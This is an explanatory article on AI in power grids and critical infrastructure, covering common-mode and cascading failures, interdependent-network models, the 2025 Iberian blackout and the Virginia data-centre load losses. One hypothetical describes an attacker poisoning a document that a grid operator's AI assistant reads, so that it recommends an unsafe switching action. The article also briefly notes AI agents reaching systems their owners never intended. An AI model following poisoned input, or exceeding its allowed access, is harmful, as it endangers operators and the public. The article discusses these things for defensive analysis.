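# Why AI is connected to power grids, defence networks and the internet, and the systemic security risks that follow

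## Why critical systems are networked and why AI is being added to them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or national security, such as power grids, water supply, telephone and internet networks, hospitals and payment systems. Armed forces depend on many of the same networks and run large ones of their own. All of these use computers to monitor and control physical equipment, and their owners have connected those computers over several decades. More recently, the owners have begun adding artificial intelligence (AI), including models that forecast the next day's electricity demand and chatbots that answer a utility's customers. AI also affects infrastructure from outside, because attackers use it, the data centres that run it draw a great deal of electricity, and some AI systems now act online with little supervision.

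These developments all raise concerns about systemic risk, the risk that a local fault or attack disables a large part of a system, or several systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the phrase to finance, where it refers to the collapse of an entire market. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a mistake in an AI-run power grid that brings a society to a halt. Much of the danger is older than AI, so it helps to know how the networks came about before asking what AI changed.

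### A reading goes out and a command comes back

Engineers divide the computers in critical systems into information technology (IT), which handles data for uses such as email, billing and cloud services, and operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, attributes many of the differences between the two to OT's direct effect on the physical world. A fault in OT can therefore have physical consequences, such as opening a valve.

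A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from long-distance lines before it enters a town. For example, a substation may have two transformers, either of which could supply the town alone on an ordinary day. On a hot afternoon, one of them starts to overheat. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the value to a small computer on the site. This is either a remote terminal unit or a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that directly operates a machine. A server in a control room many miles away polls the site for new values at a fixed interval; NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. The reading travels by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The server compares it with a limit, and an alarm appears on an operator's screen.

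The operator decides to take the transformer out of service. The command goes back over the same link to the site computer, which passes it to a breaker. The breaker opens, and the second transformer picks up the whole load. The control room reads and commands distant equipment through a system called supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA.

A person approved the action here, but protective relays, which cut off a line when they detect a fault, have local programming and can act without instructions from the control room. In closed-loop control, a system's output changes equipment without a person approving each action. Power systems relied on this kind of control long before anyone proposed using AI for it.

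IT systems connect at a higher level, because office staff want the same readings for planning, billing and maintenance. In NIST's sample SCADA layout, the corporate network can reach every control centre. A well-run utility puts firewalls and other barriers in between, but a chain of connections still runs from an office computer to the breaker.

### Why operators connected the equipment

Early operational technology (OT) was isolated. According to NIST, it ran its own protocols on specialised hardware and bore little resemblance to office computing. Operators gradually gave up that isolation, for mostly sensible reasons.

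Distance was an obvious reason to network critical systems. A large SCADA system can include hundreds of remote units, and few utilities could afford a crew at each site around the clock. NIST describes SCADA as a technology for dispersed assets where gathering data centrally matters as much as control.

Power grids also have to be controlled quickly, because generation must match demand from second to second. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which in North America should stay at 60 hertz. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on power transmission and distribution, warn that software monitoring the grid must treat a drop of just 0.2 hertz as a major event. People cannot reliably react to second-to-second changes, which is NIST's argument for automatic controllers. ERCOT, the company that operates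 most of the Texas grid, makes a related case for decision-support software in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), starting from the need to respond quickly as demand and generation change.

Wind and solar plants make balancing the grid harder because their output follows the weather and there are many more of them than there were coal and gas plants. The commercial products that Stewart and colleagues list include programs that forecast renewable output and others that coordinate small generators and batteries across a region. These programs work only if the sites report what they are producing and accept instructions. The white paper also mentions that some of the companies in this business don't last, so responsibility for the equipment changes hands.

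Maintenance is another reason to connect these systems. Field sites often have remote access so that staff can diagnose and repair equipment without driving there. According to NIST, this access usually runs over a separate modem or wide-area connection. Manufacturers that service equipment for many utilities want the same kind of access for the same reason.

Small utilities also have hardly any staff. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), a report for the news outlet Semafor, the acting US undersecretary of energy, Alexander Fitzsimmons, describes rural municipal utilities "where you have one person working on IT". Some of them supply military installations. Fitzsimmons was talking about defence against hackers, not reasons for connecting systems, but a utility of that size will not write its own software. Stewart and colleagues find that smaller utilities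 tend to buy finished products and rely on third-party services, while larger ones can try out several tools on their own test equipment. Smaller utilities also often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed.

The last reason is price. Ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols cost less than custom equipment and do more, and NIST says improvements in cost and performance encouraged this shift. Giving every remote site its own communication channel is the simplest design, but it is expensive, so some utilities have several sites share one. If a shared channel fails, the control room can stop receiving data from several sites at once.

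NIST says this has left OT significantly less isolated from the outside world than it used to be. In security terms, its attack surface has grown, meaning there are more points at which an outsider could try to enter or influence a system. Fitzsimmons says the attack surface of the US grid is also growing as the grid expands to supply AI. He says the country has so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, but he thinks intruders are probably already waiting inside the IT networks of some critical infrastructure.

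### What AI adds to the connections

Utilities were using statistical models and simple machine learning well before ChatGPT, but their interest in AI has grown. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told the trade publication Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI as recently as five years ago were now using it, along with cloud computing and drones, in new projects. Its uses in control rooms range from forecasting to helping with outage schedules. Most of these uses add new connections because of what the models need to work.

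AI models need live data from many sources. According to Stewart and colleagues, a conventional SCADA system typically delivers one sample every 4 seconds, while a phasor measurement unit, a sensor that tracks voltage and current much more finely, delivers 30 samples a second, or 120 times as many. A model for predicting outages might combine both with weather readings, maintenance records and the history of past faults, which utilities have usually kept in separate databases. The white paper recommends bringing them together in one store and feeding the models continuously. This helps engineers, but the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies warn in their joint guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, that centralised operational data can also help an attacker plan a more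 precisely targeted attack on the equipment.

Many AI products also rely on a cloud service, meaning another company's computers, reached over a network. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. A utility that doesn't ask can end up with an outside connection it didn't plan for.

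A relay can run the same logic for decades, but an AI model trained on last year's conditions loses accuracy as the plant, the weather or the customers change, which engineers call drift. Models therefore need regular updating and testing, which means repeatedly delivering new software to a part of the network that used to change rarely. Each delivery could give an attacker a way in or introduce an accidental error by the supplier.

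AI does not have to run in the cloud. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, states that the critical infrastructure protection rules of NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, currently allow no cloud service. The laboratory's design for a control-room language model therefore runs on the utility's own premises, on hardware as modest as a laptop. Dairyland Power Cooperative built a private AI system, which it now offers to other rural cooperatives, partly to avoid the risks of public models. Response times sometimes require local AI too. If a battery must respond within one second and a round trip to a distant server takes five, the model has to run near the battery.

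The added exposure therefore depends on how a utility installs AI, and the rules leave a gap here. Many smaller utilities, which have the fewest people to watch the new connections, face lighter regulation than large ones. Stewart and colleagues report that this lighter regulation has led these utilities to move to the cloud quickly, and probably to do the same with AI.

### Who keeps the savings and who bears the loss

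Connections can add up to a dangerous system even when there is a good reason for each one. This is partly because the company that decides to connect keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the cost of a rare, system-wide failure. Economists call such a cost an externality.

Suppose a utility can save $1 million a year by connecting a set of substations to a vendor's service. The connection brings a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that would cost the utility $20 million in repairs and lost sales, and would cost everyone else $2 billion in spoiled goods, closed factories and more serious harm. The utility's expected loss is $20,000 a year, so connecting looks like an excellent deal. For society as a whole, the expected loss is $2.02 million a year, about twice the saving. A utility that calculates its own risk carefully and correctly would still connect, because the $2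 billion doesn't appear in its accounts.

There is some evidence that real operators reason this way, but little of it is direct. Stewart and colleagues write that many small utilities will adopt AI despite its perceived and real risks because they fear missing out on efficiency gains and lower costs. The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC includes a hypothetical business case for using AI to predict generator failures. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness, and the risk it lists is replacing parts too early. Its stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance crew and the equipment's owners. The business case leaves out the people who would lose power in an outage, although it sets security requirements and the surrounding guidance takes public safety seriously.

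The incentive problem should lead operators to underspend on protections whose benefits go mainly to others. The town utility that supplies a military base is an example, since its budget comes from the town's electricity bills but losing the base would affect the whole country. It does not follow that operators connect too much. Connections help outsiders too, because a control room that can see a fault and isolate it in minutes spares its customers a long outage. Regulation and fines also make operators bear some of the cost to others. Staying disconnected carries its own risk, particularly if Stewart and colleagues are right that the mix of loads and generators is becoming too complex for human planners to keep in their heads.

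### Failing together and failing in turn

A local problem can become a large one in two ways. In a common-mode failure, several components fail together because they share a cause, such as the same software, setting or supplier. In a cascading failure, the loss of one component overloads or disables the next.

The substation can suffer either kind of failure. If a relay guards each of its two transformers and both relays run the same faulty software, both will disconnect their transformers when the fault occurs, and the town will go dark even though neither relay affected the other. Even if the relays work perfectly, the first transformer could overheat and drop out on an afternoon too hot for the second to carry the full load. The second would then drop out because the first did.

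Engineers have long defended against chance failures with redundancy, which means installing two of something where one would do. Common causes undermine that defence, and a simple formula from reliability engineering, the beta-factor model, shows by how much. Let q be the probability that a component fails over some period, and let b be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both components. Then

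P(both fail) = ((1 − b)q)² + bq

The first term covers separate bad luck. Each component fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − b)q, and the two have to coincide, so the formula multiplies that number by itself. The second term covers the shared cause. One event with probability bq takes out both, so nothing gets squared. For a component that fails one time in a hundred (q = 0.01), the results look like this:

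| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Probability that both fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1 in 900 |

If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the risk of losing both components roughly doubles. If one in ten does, the risk is about eleven times as high. Adding a third identical component barely helps if the shared cause disables all three. With b at 0.1, the chance of total failure falls only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, whereas a third component would cut it a hundredfold if all failures were independent. Buying the second relay from a different maker reduces the risk much more, because it lowers b. It also requires two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training, an expense that the incentive problem discourages.

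Nobody knows b precisely, least of all for new software, and the formula assumes that failures are accidental. An attacker who finds a flaw in one relay will use it on the other, so against that attacker b is close to 1. NIST also cautions that the large amount of redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

AI can create dependencies between organisations as well as inside them. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI supply chain" for everything an AI system depends on, including training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. They argue that tampering with this chain can create a common-mode risk, in which a single fault affects organisations that are otherwise independent. For example, a water company and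 a grid operator with no physical connection may run the same model.

Cascades work differently because a failure needs a path from each system to the next. In an example from NIST, a microwave communication network fails, and a utility can no longer monitor or control part of the grid. As a result, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. The imbalance spreads and causes blackouts over a wide area, cutting power to refineries, pipelines and water treatment works. Power failures can also disable communications, and researchers have built network models to test whether this mutual dependence makes both systems more fragile.

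Variety protects against common causes, while spare capacity and barriers between regions slow a cascade. Real events can combine the two. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that looks things up in manuals and bulletins, and an attacker corrupts one of those documents. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and neighbouring systems come under strain. If several operators used the same assistant and it read the same bulletin, a common cause would start several cascades, and the link between them would not appear on a map of the power lines.

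### Four roles for AI

People who say that AI threatens the grid can mean very different things, and arguments about the threat often go wrong because of this. AI can play four roles in an infrastructure failure.

AI can be a component that does its job badly or that someone corrupts, such as the assistant in the scenario above or a forecasting model that has drifted. Most AI in operational technology (OT) today is a component of this kind. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models tend to be used close to the equipment, and language models in the business offices.

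Attackers can use AI to find a weak point faster, write malicious code or compose a convincing email, even if the target contains no AI. A utility therefore can't protect itself from such attacks by banning AI from its own network. Thapa and colleagues expect this use of AI to lower the cost of an attack and shorten the time defenders have to respond.

AI can be connected to a power grid as an electricity load. Stewart and colleagues point out that planners used to forecast demand largely from the weather and the time of day, whereas a data centre's demand depends on what its users and AI systems are doing. Because this load can be very large and change quickly, it can cause problems for a grid even without a hacker or software fault.

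Finally, AI can be an independent actor. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal, and it might access a system that neither its owner nor any attacker meant it to. Older threat lists rarely account for this. In their survey, Thapa and colleagues list the adversaries as opportunists, insiders, criminals, hacktivists and states, all of them people or groups of people.

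## Does coupling power and communication networks make both more fragile?

Control rooms depend on communication links, and those links need electricity, so a failure could spread from one network to the other and back. Two groups of researchers modelled this and reached opposite conclusions. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 offers a partial test of both conclusions.

### A failure that passes back and forth

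*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010) presents the best-known model. It has two networks, for example power stations (A) and the computers that control them (B). Each has the same number of nodes, joined by random links. Every node in A has a partner in B, and neither partner can work without the other.

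To keep working, a node must also belong to its network's giant component, the one large cluster of connected nodes that spans the network. In the model, any smaller cluster that breaks away stops working, even if nothing inside it is damaged.

Suppose each node has four links on average and 40% of the nodes in A fail at random. Their partners in B fail too, so 60% of each network is left. Some of the survivors in A are now cut off from the giant component and stop working, which leaves 53%, and their partners in B fail with them. B has different links, so the losses strand a different set of nodes there, and only 43% remain. The partners of those nodes then fail in A, which breaks up further and falls to 39%. The next three steps leave 36%, 34% and 33%. The losses are slowing by this point, but they continue until neither network has a cluster of any useful size.

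If only 35% of the nodes fail at the start, the same process stops by itself with about 46% of each network still working. A small difference in the initial damage therefore determines whether the networks keep partly working or collapse completely.

The mathematics shows why. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction still working at the end. For random networks,

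single network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

coupled pair: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a surviving node has a link to the giant component. A node in the coupled pair needs such a link in both networks, so the chance is squared. A single network keeps a giant component as long as p is above 1/k, but a coupled pair needs p to be above about 2.4554/k. With k = 4, those thresholds are 0.25 and 0.61, so the single network collapses after losing 75% of its nodes and the pair after losing about 39%.

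Squaring also makes the collapse abrupt. In a single network, the giant component shrinks gradually to nothing as the network approaches its threshold. In a coupled pair, a small working cluster can't sustain itself, because the square of a small chance is tiny. With k = 4, about 31% of nodes still work just above the threshold, and essentially none do just below it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats abrupt collapse as the distinguishing feature of interdependent networks. An operator watching for gradual decline would get little warning.

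Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, meaning nodes with very many links, stop being an advantage when two networks are coupled. Hubs help a single network survive random failures because they hold much of it together. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network that fails early. For the same average number of links, a network with big hubs also has more nodes with very few links, which are the easiest to cut off.

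### When more communication helps

In this model, communications can pass on failures without helping anyone stop them, so adding connections between the networks can only do harm. In practice, utilities install communications largely to detect trouble and respond to it.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014; published in Scientific Reports in 2017) adds that benefit back into the model. It also changes how failures spread within the modelled grid. Buldyrev's rules depend only on which nodes are connected, but when a power line fails, its electricity reroutes along parallel paths, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

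The researchers used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links as their test case. To make a communication network, they copied the grid's layout and randomly rewired 10% of the links. They then connected a varying share of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the communication network. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements and calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve overloaded lines. It could only control sites connected to it.

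The team tested three versions of this "smart grid", as well as Buldyrev's rules. In the main comparison of the smart grids, they disabled 5% of the nodes at random and observed the effect of increasing the coupling.

| Model | How a failure crosses between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev's rules | A failed node disables its partner at once | More fragile |
| Ideal smart grid | It doesn't, because batteries keep communications running | More robust |
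| Non-ideal smart grid | A site that loses half its load has a 50% chance of losing its communication node | More robust |
| Vulnerable smart grid | As in the non-ideal version, but generators and loads also fail as soon as their communication node does | More fragile |

In the two middle rows, coupling helped even when power cuts could disable communications. It did harm when grid equipment stopped working the moment it lost its communication link. Korkali and colleagues call this assumption extreme and say it departs substantially from industry design standards. Protective relays, for instance, can act without the control room.

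So the disagreement is largely about what equipment does when it loses contact, which an engineer can choose. The same choice arises with AI devices that need an internet connection to function. A utility that installed many of them without a local fallback would move its grid towards the bottom row of the table.

The reply is limited because Korkali and colleagues simulated only random failures and a control centre that always sends the best instructions its data allow. They acknowledge that automation can let a cyberattack reach more critical components, but they didn't simulate one. An intruder or a badly wrong AI controller could use the same links to send harmful commands, and batteries would then keep those links working.

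A third result concerns connections between power grids, which carry electricity as well as information. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that raising the connectivity between two networks from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed extra load. Beyond a certain point, more connections increased the risk. In each of Korkali and colleagues' models, by contrast, the best level of coupling was either none or full. The two results can both be right, since a network that absorbs load from its neighbour can also pass its own problems back.

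### How the Iberian grid collapsed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a trade magazine article. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe the blackout as the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high.

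Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated during two separate periods. Operators calmed the oscillations, partly by reducing exports, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up.

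The grid then had too few ways to bring the voltage back down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when they cut their output. Some conventional plants did less than the rules required. Staff had to switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

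At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces almost immediately after that. Protective equipment disconnects a plant when the voltage gets too high, but these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants that remained. POWER puts the total loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts in the roughly 78 seconds after 12:32:00.

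Shared causes made this cascade worse. Plants with the same fixed settings all failed to respond to the rising voltage, and the panel found that many protection settings broke the applicable requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. In *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica says that at least nine disconnections were incorrect because the voltage on the transmission network was still within limits. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the generators, and it insists in the same statement that it did not fail. But it also cites simulations, run by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout would not have happened if certain conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power.

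The final safeguard was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation runs short. It worked as designed but couldn't stop a collapse that began with high voltage, because disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, and the rest of Europe kept power.

Investigators found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, ruled one out when she presented the government's inquiry in June 2025 (La Nación, *España afirma que apagón se debió a factores técnicos, no a ciberataque*). The inquiry, published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, had a separate cybersecurity working group that included the heads of the military cyber command. In October 2025, Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the European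 findings indicated an attack either (The Sun, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, 2025). The simplified diagram of causes in the panel's final slides does not include an attack, an AI system or a communications failure.

### The phones went down after the power

The Iberian blackout cut telecom traffic by 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos* (2025). The engineer Héctor Esteban explained in Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025) that a call or message needs power at every point along its path. A charged phone therefore can't place a call or send a message if the mast or an exchange further along has no power.

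How much service people lost depended heavily on backup power. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) compared mobile operators in Portugal that had lost power from the same grid. It found that strong backup markedly reduced the effect on one operator, while limited backup led to a widespread collapse at another. The operator with strong backup was much closer to the ideal version in the Korkali experiment.

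The failure also reached places that still had power. The Canary Islands have their own electricity system, and Ekos' *Las cifras que muestran la extraordinaria magnitud del apagón eléctrico* lists them among the areas that the blackout did not affect. Yet González (2025), in *Phones Ring Again in Spain as Telecommunications Gradually Recover*, reported that the network there collapsed at 22:30 mainland time, about ten hours after the blackout began. It probably failed because it relied on equipment on the mainland.

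Telefónica, Vodafone, MasOrange and Digi said they had restored more than 90% of their services about 22 hours after the collapse, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Telefónica, Vodafone, MasOrange and Digi have already recovered more than 90%* (2025).

### What helped to bring the power back

Most power stations need electricity to start up, so operators had to rebuild the grid using neighbours that still had power and the few plants that can start without outside supply, known as a "black start". According to ENTSO-E (2025), operators re-energised the eastern part of the connection with France at 13:35. Portugal's two black-start plants failed on their first attempts and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain to Portugal came back at 18:36 and sped up Portugal's recovery. The longest outages lasted 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to POWER.

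Red Eléctrica says its staff carried out more than 7,000 switching operations remotely during the restoration. Without remote control, each would have needed a person at the site or some other way to pass on the instruction, and the phones barely worked that day. This is probably the best evidence from Iberia for Korkali's side of the argument, although the figure is the company's own and it is impossible to know how the restoration would have gone without the communication links.

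Communication problems also slowed the recovery in places. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, an account of the final report by the German technology outlet heise, mentions such problems between several distribution companies and large grid users. In October 2026 Spain's competition regulator criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The regulator wants the company to exercise more control over the plants that restart the grid, and warns that the restoration process has never been fully tested.

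Neither model describes the blackout well. In Buldyrev's model, the loss of communications brings down more of the power grid, but there is no sign that this happened during the collapse. Communications failures affected the grid only afterwards, by slowing its recovery. Korkali's simulation couldn't have produced the blackout either, because its equations assume normal voltage throughout the grid and leave out reactive power, which the paper calls "not a particularly good assumption". Its control centre also acts once a minute, but only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of the lines to France.

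Those 24 seconds are a reason to automate voltage control, and The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called for automated control faster than human operators. A generator can do this without AI or even a communication link, by measuring the voltage at its own terminals and adjusting. Red Eléctrica has introduced a service in which plants follow voltage targets, and 12.5 gigawatts of capacity had joined by April 2026, including 4.5 gigawatts of renewables, cogeneration and waste plants.

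The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced a decree that will require Spanish telecoms operators to have enough backup power to keep 75% of the population covered for four hours after a grid failure. The requirement will be phased in gradually. In the April 2025 blackout, four hours of coverage would have ended at about 4:30 p.m., shortly after the first of Portugal's black-start plants started up.

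## Data centres leaving the grid together in Northern Virginia

In Spain and Portugal, power plants disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. Large electricity users can cause similar problems by disconnecting. Three times since 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia have switched to their own backup power almost simultaneously. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid on 10 July 2024, a similar amount on 17 February 2025 and about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 megawatts.

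None of these events caused a blackout. Grid operators have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but they had not planned for so much demand to disappear at once. The 2024 and 2026 events each began with an ordinary line fault that the utility's equipment handled correctly. The data centres did not stay connected during the brief disturbance, which engineers call failing to ride through the fault.

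### Six dips in 82 seconds

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the 2024 event. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. An arrestor normally diverts lightning surges to the ground, but this one left a permanent short circuit. Relays detected the fault, and breakers disconnected the line after 42 milliseconds.

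Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, such as those caused by lightning or a branch brushing a wire. Utilities therefore program breakers to reclose, or reconnect the line automatically, in case the fault has gone. The breakers at each end of this line tried three times, but the fault was still there, so each attempt created another short circuit. Both ends reconnected together on the first attempt and separately on the next two, which made six faults in 82 seconds, including the original.

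A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it. During the faults, the voltage in the area that lost load fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

At the third dip, 15.9 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. Data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 megawatts lost that evening.

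### How a data centre decides to leave

Computers can crash if they lose power for even a fraction of a second, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) that take over when the grid voltage drops. Some data centres install central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put a unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each rack of servers. Many UPSs use batteries, which last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or to keep the computers running until a backup generator starts. While a UPS carries the load, that demand disappears from the grid. If the grid voltage recovers, which usually takes milliseconds, the UPS switches the load back.

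Other data centres use rotary systems, in which a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Staff usually have to return the load to the grid by hand, so a single dip can keep it off the grid for a long time.

Some data centres also count dips. If their controls detect a set number, typically three within one minute, they move the load to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. Owners can add this scheme to a battery system that would otherwise return to the grid by itself.

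On 10 July the first three dips came at 0, 0.5 and 15.9 seconds, so a counter with the typical settings would have triggered on the third. The counters and the reclosing breakers both worked as programmed, and NERC attributes most of the lost load to this interaction between them.

One possible remedy is to make fewer reclosing attempts. If the utility had left out the attempts at 15.9 and 21.3 seconds and kept the last two, at 76.2 and 81.7 seconds, no one-minute period would have contained more than two dips, and a counter with the typical settings would never have triggered. However, fewer attempts would mean fewer chances to restore a line quickly after a temporary fault. NERC advises utilities to consider sensitive loads when they configure reclosing, but doesn't recommend a particular timetable.

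### Why frequency and voltage rise

Generators can't reduce their output instantly. When load vanishes, turbines go on receiving the same steam, gas or water for a short time, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster. The grid's frequency follows their speed. In the first moments,

rate of rise in frequency = f × L / (2E)

where f is the normal frequency, L is the lost load and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines on the grid. If E is 1.5 million megawatt-seconds, a round number for illustration, losing 1,500 megawatts makes the frequency rise by 0.03 hertz per second. On a grid with a tenth of that stored energy, the same loss makes it rise by 0.3 hertz per second. Automatic controls then cut generation and slow the rise.

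Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronised grid covering most of eastern North America, so a local loss of demand has a small effect on frequency. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Texas has a separate, much smaller grid. Brandon Owens, founder of the energy data platform AIxEnergy, describes eight events there between November 2020 and March 2023, in each of which about 400 to 700 megawatts of demand was lost near an industrial site on the Gulf Coast. Frequency reached about 60.11 hertz, higher than in Virginia in 2024 or 2026.

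The rise in voltage is more local. Lines lose some voltage as they carry current to a load, and utilities compensate by connecting capacitors, which raise the voltage. When the load disconnects, most of that loss disappears but the capacitors stay connected, so the voltage rises. In July 2024 it reached 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down.

### The larger loss of July 2026

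The 2026 event began with another mechanical failure. At 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled free of its fitting near a substation, apparently because badly tightened bolts had led to overheating, according to preliminary slides from the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The utility's protection cleared each fault within two or three cycles of the current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

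Dominion's log allows a comparison with 2024. All the times in this table count from the first fault.

| Event | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends of the line reconnect and fault again | 0.5 seconds | About 1 second or less |
| Each end tries a second time | 15.9 and 21.3 seconds | 16 and 21 seconds |
| Main loss of load | 1,260 MW at 15.9 seconds | 2,970 MW at 24 seconds |
| Each end tries a third time | 76.2 and 81.7 seconds | 76 and 81 seconds |

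The breakers followed a nearly identical timetable on both days. Utilities in the area were apparently still using it, at least on this line, 18 months after NERC published its advice on reclosing.

By the time the 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected in 2026, the line had faulted four times in 21 seconds, enough to trigger a typical counting scheme. In its preliminary findings, PJM says the cause was probably the data centres' poor voltage ride-through, but does not name the counting scheme.

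About a minute after this loss, another 1,099 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid. PJM attributes this second drop to high voltage caused by the first data centres disconnecting.

The two drops add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM and Dominion give a total of approximately 3,800. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 3,869 megawatts, from 17,448 to 13,579. Demand across PJM's whole territory, which covers a large part of the eastern United States, fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Perhaps some load returned between the two drops, or the companies measured over slightly different periods. Their preliminary findings don't explain the gap.

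The timing is harder to reconcile. Wharton marks the 96,205-megawatt figure at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's log records the second drop. Either the log is delayed or more than 2,970 megawatts left the grid at the start. The total of about 3,800 megawatts is therefore more reliable than the exact split.

The grid absorbed the loss well. PJM's exports to its neighbours jumped from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in half a minute, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM's control room cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that the reliability standard allows. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, compared with hours in 2024.

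### The common cause and the cascade

The main loss in 2024 was a common-mode failure. The data centres experienced the same voltage dips, and many responded in the same way. One disconnection didn't need to trigger the next. In the beta-factor model, nearly all of the risk would come from the shared cause, so adding up each site's chance of disconnecting on its own would have missed it.

Clustering data centres increases this risk, because a voltage dip is deepest close to the fault. Dominion's two largest clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts, although they don't necessarily peak together. The load lost in July 2026 equalled about 60% of those two maximums combined.

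The data centres had different owners and equipment makers, and NERC found many variations in how sites responded, but similar rules were common enough to remove 1,260 megawatts of demand at once. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, a report from the industry research group ESIG, compares this with the North American blackout of 2003, when power plants had protection settings that made sense individually but caused a huge amount of generation to disconnect together.

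The first drop in 2026 also had a shared cause. If PJM is right, the second was a cascade, in which the first data centres to leave the grid raised the voltage and the high voltage caused more to leave. The evidence for a cascade is weaker than the evidence for a common cause. The line's last two faults came 15 and 10 seconds before the second drop in Dominion's log, so further voltage dips may have contributed.

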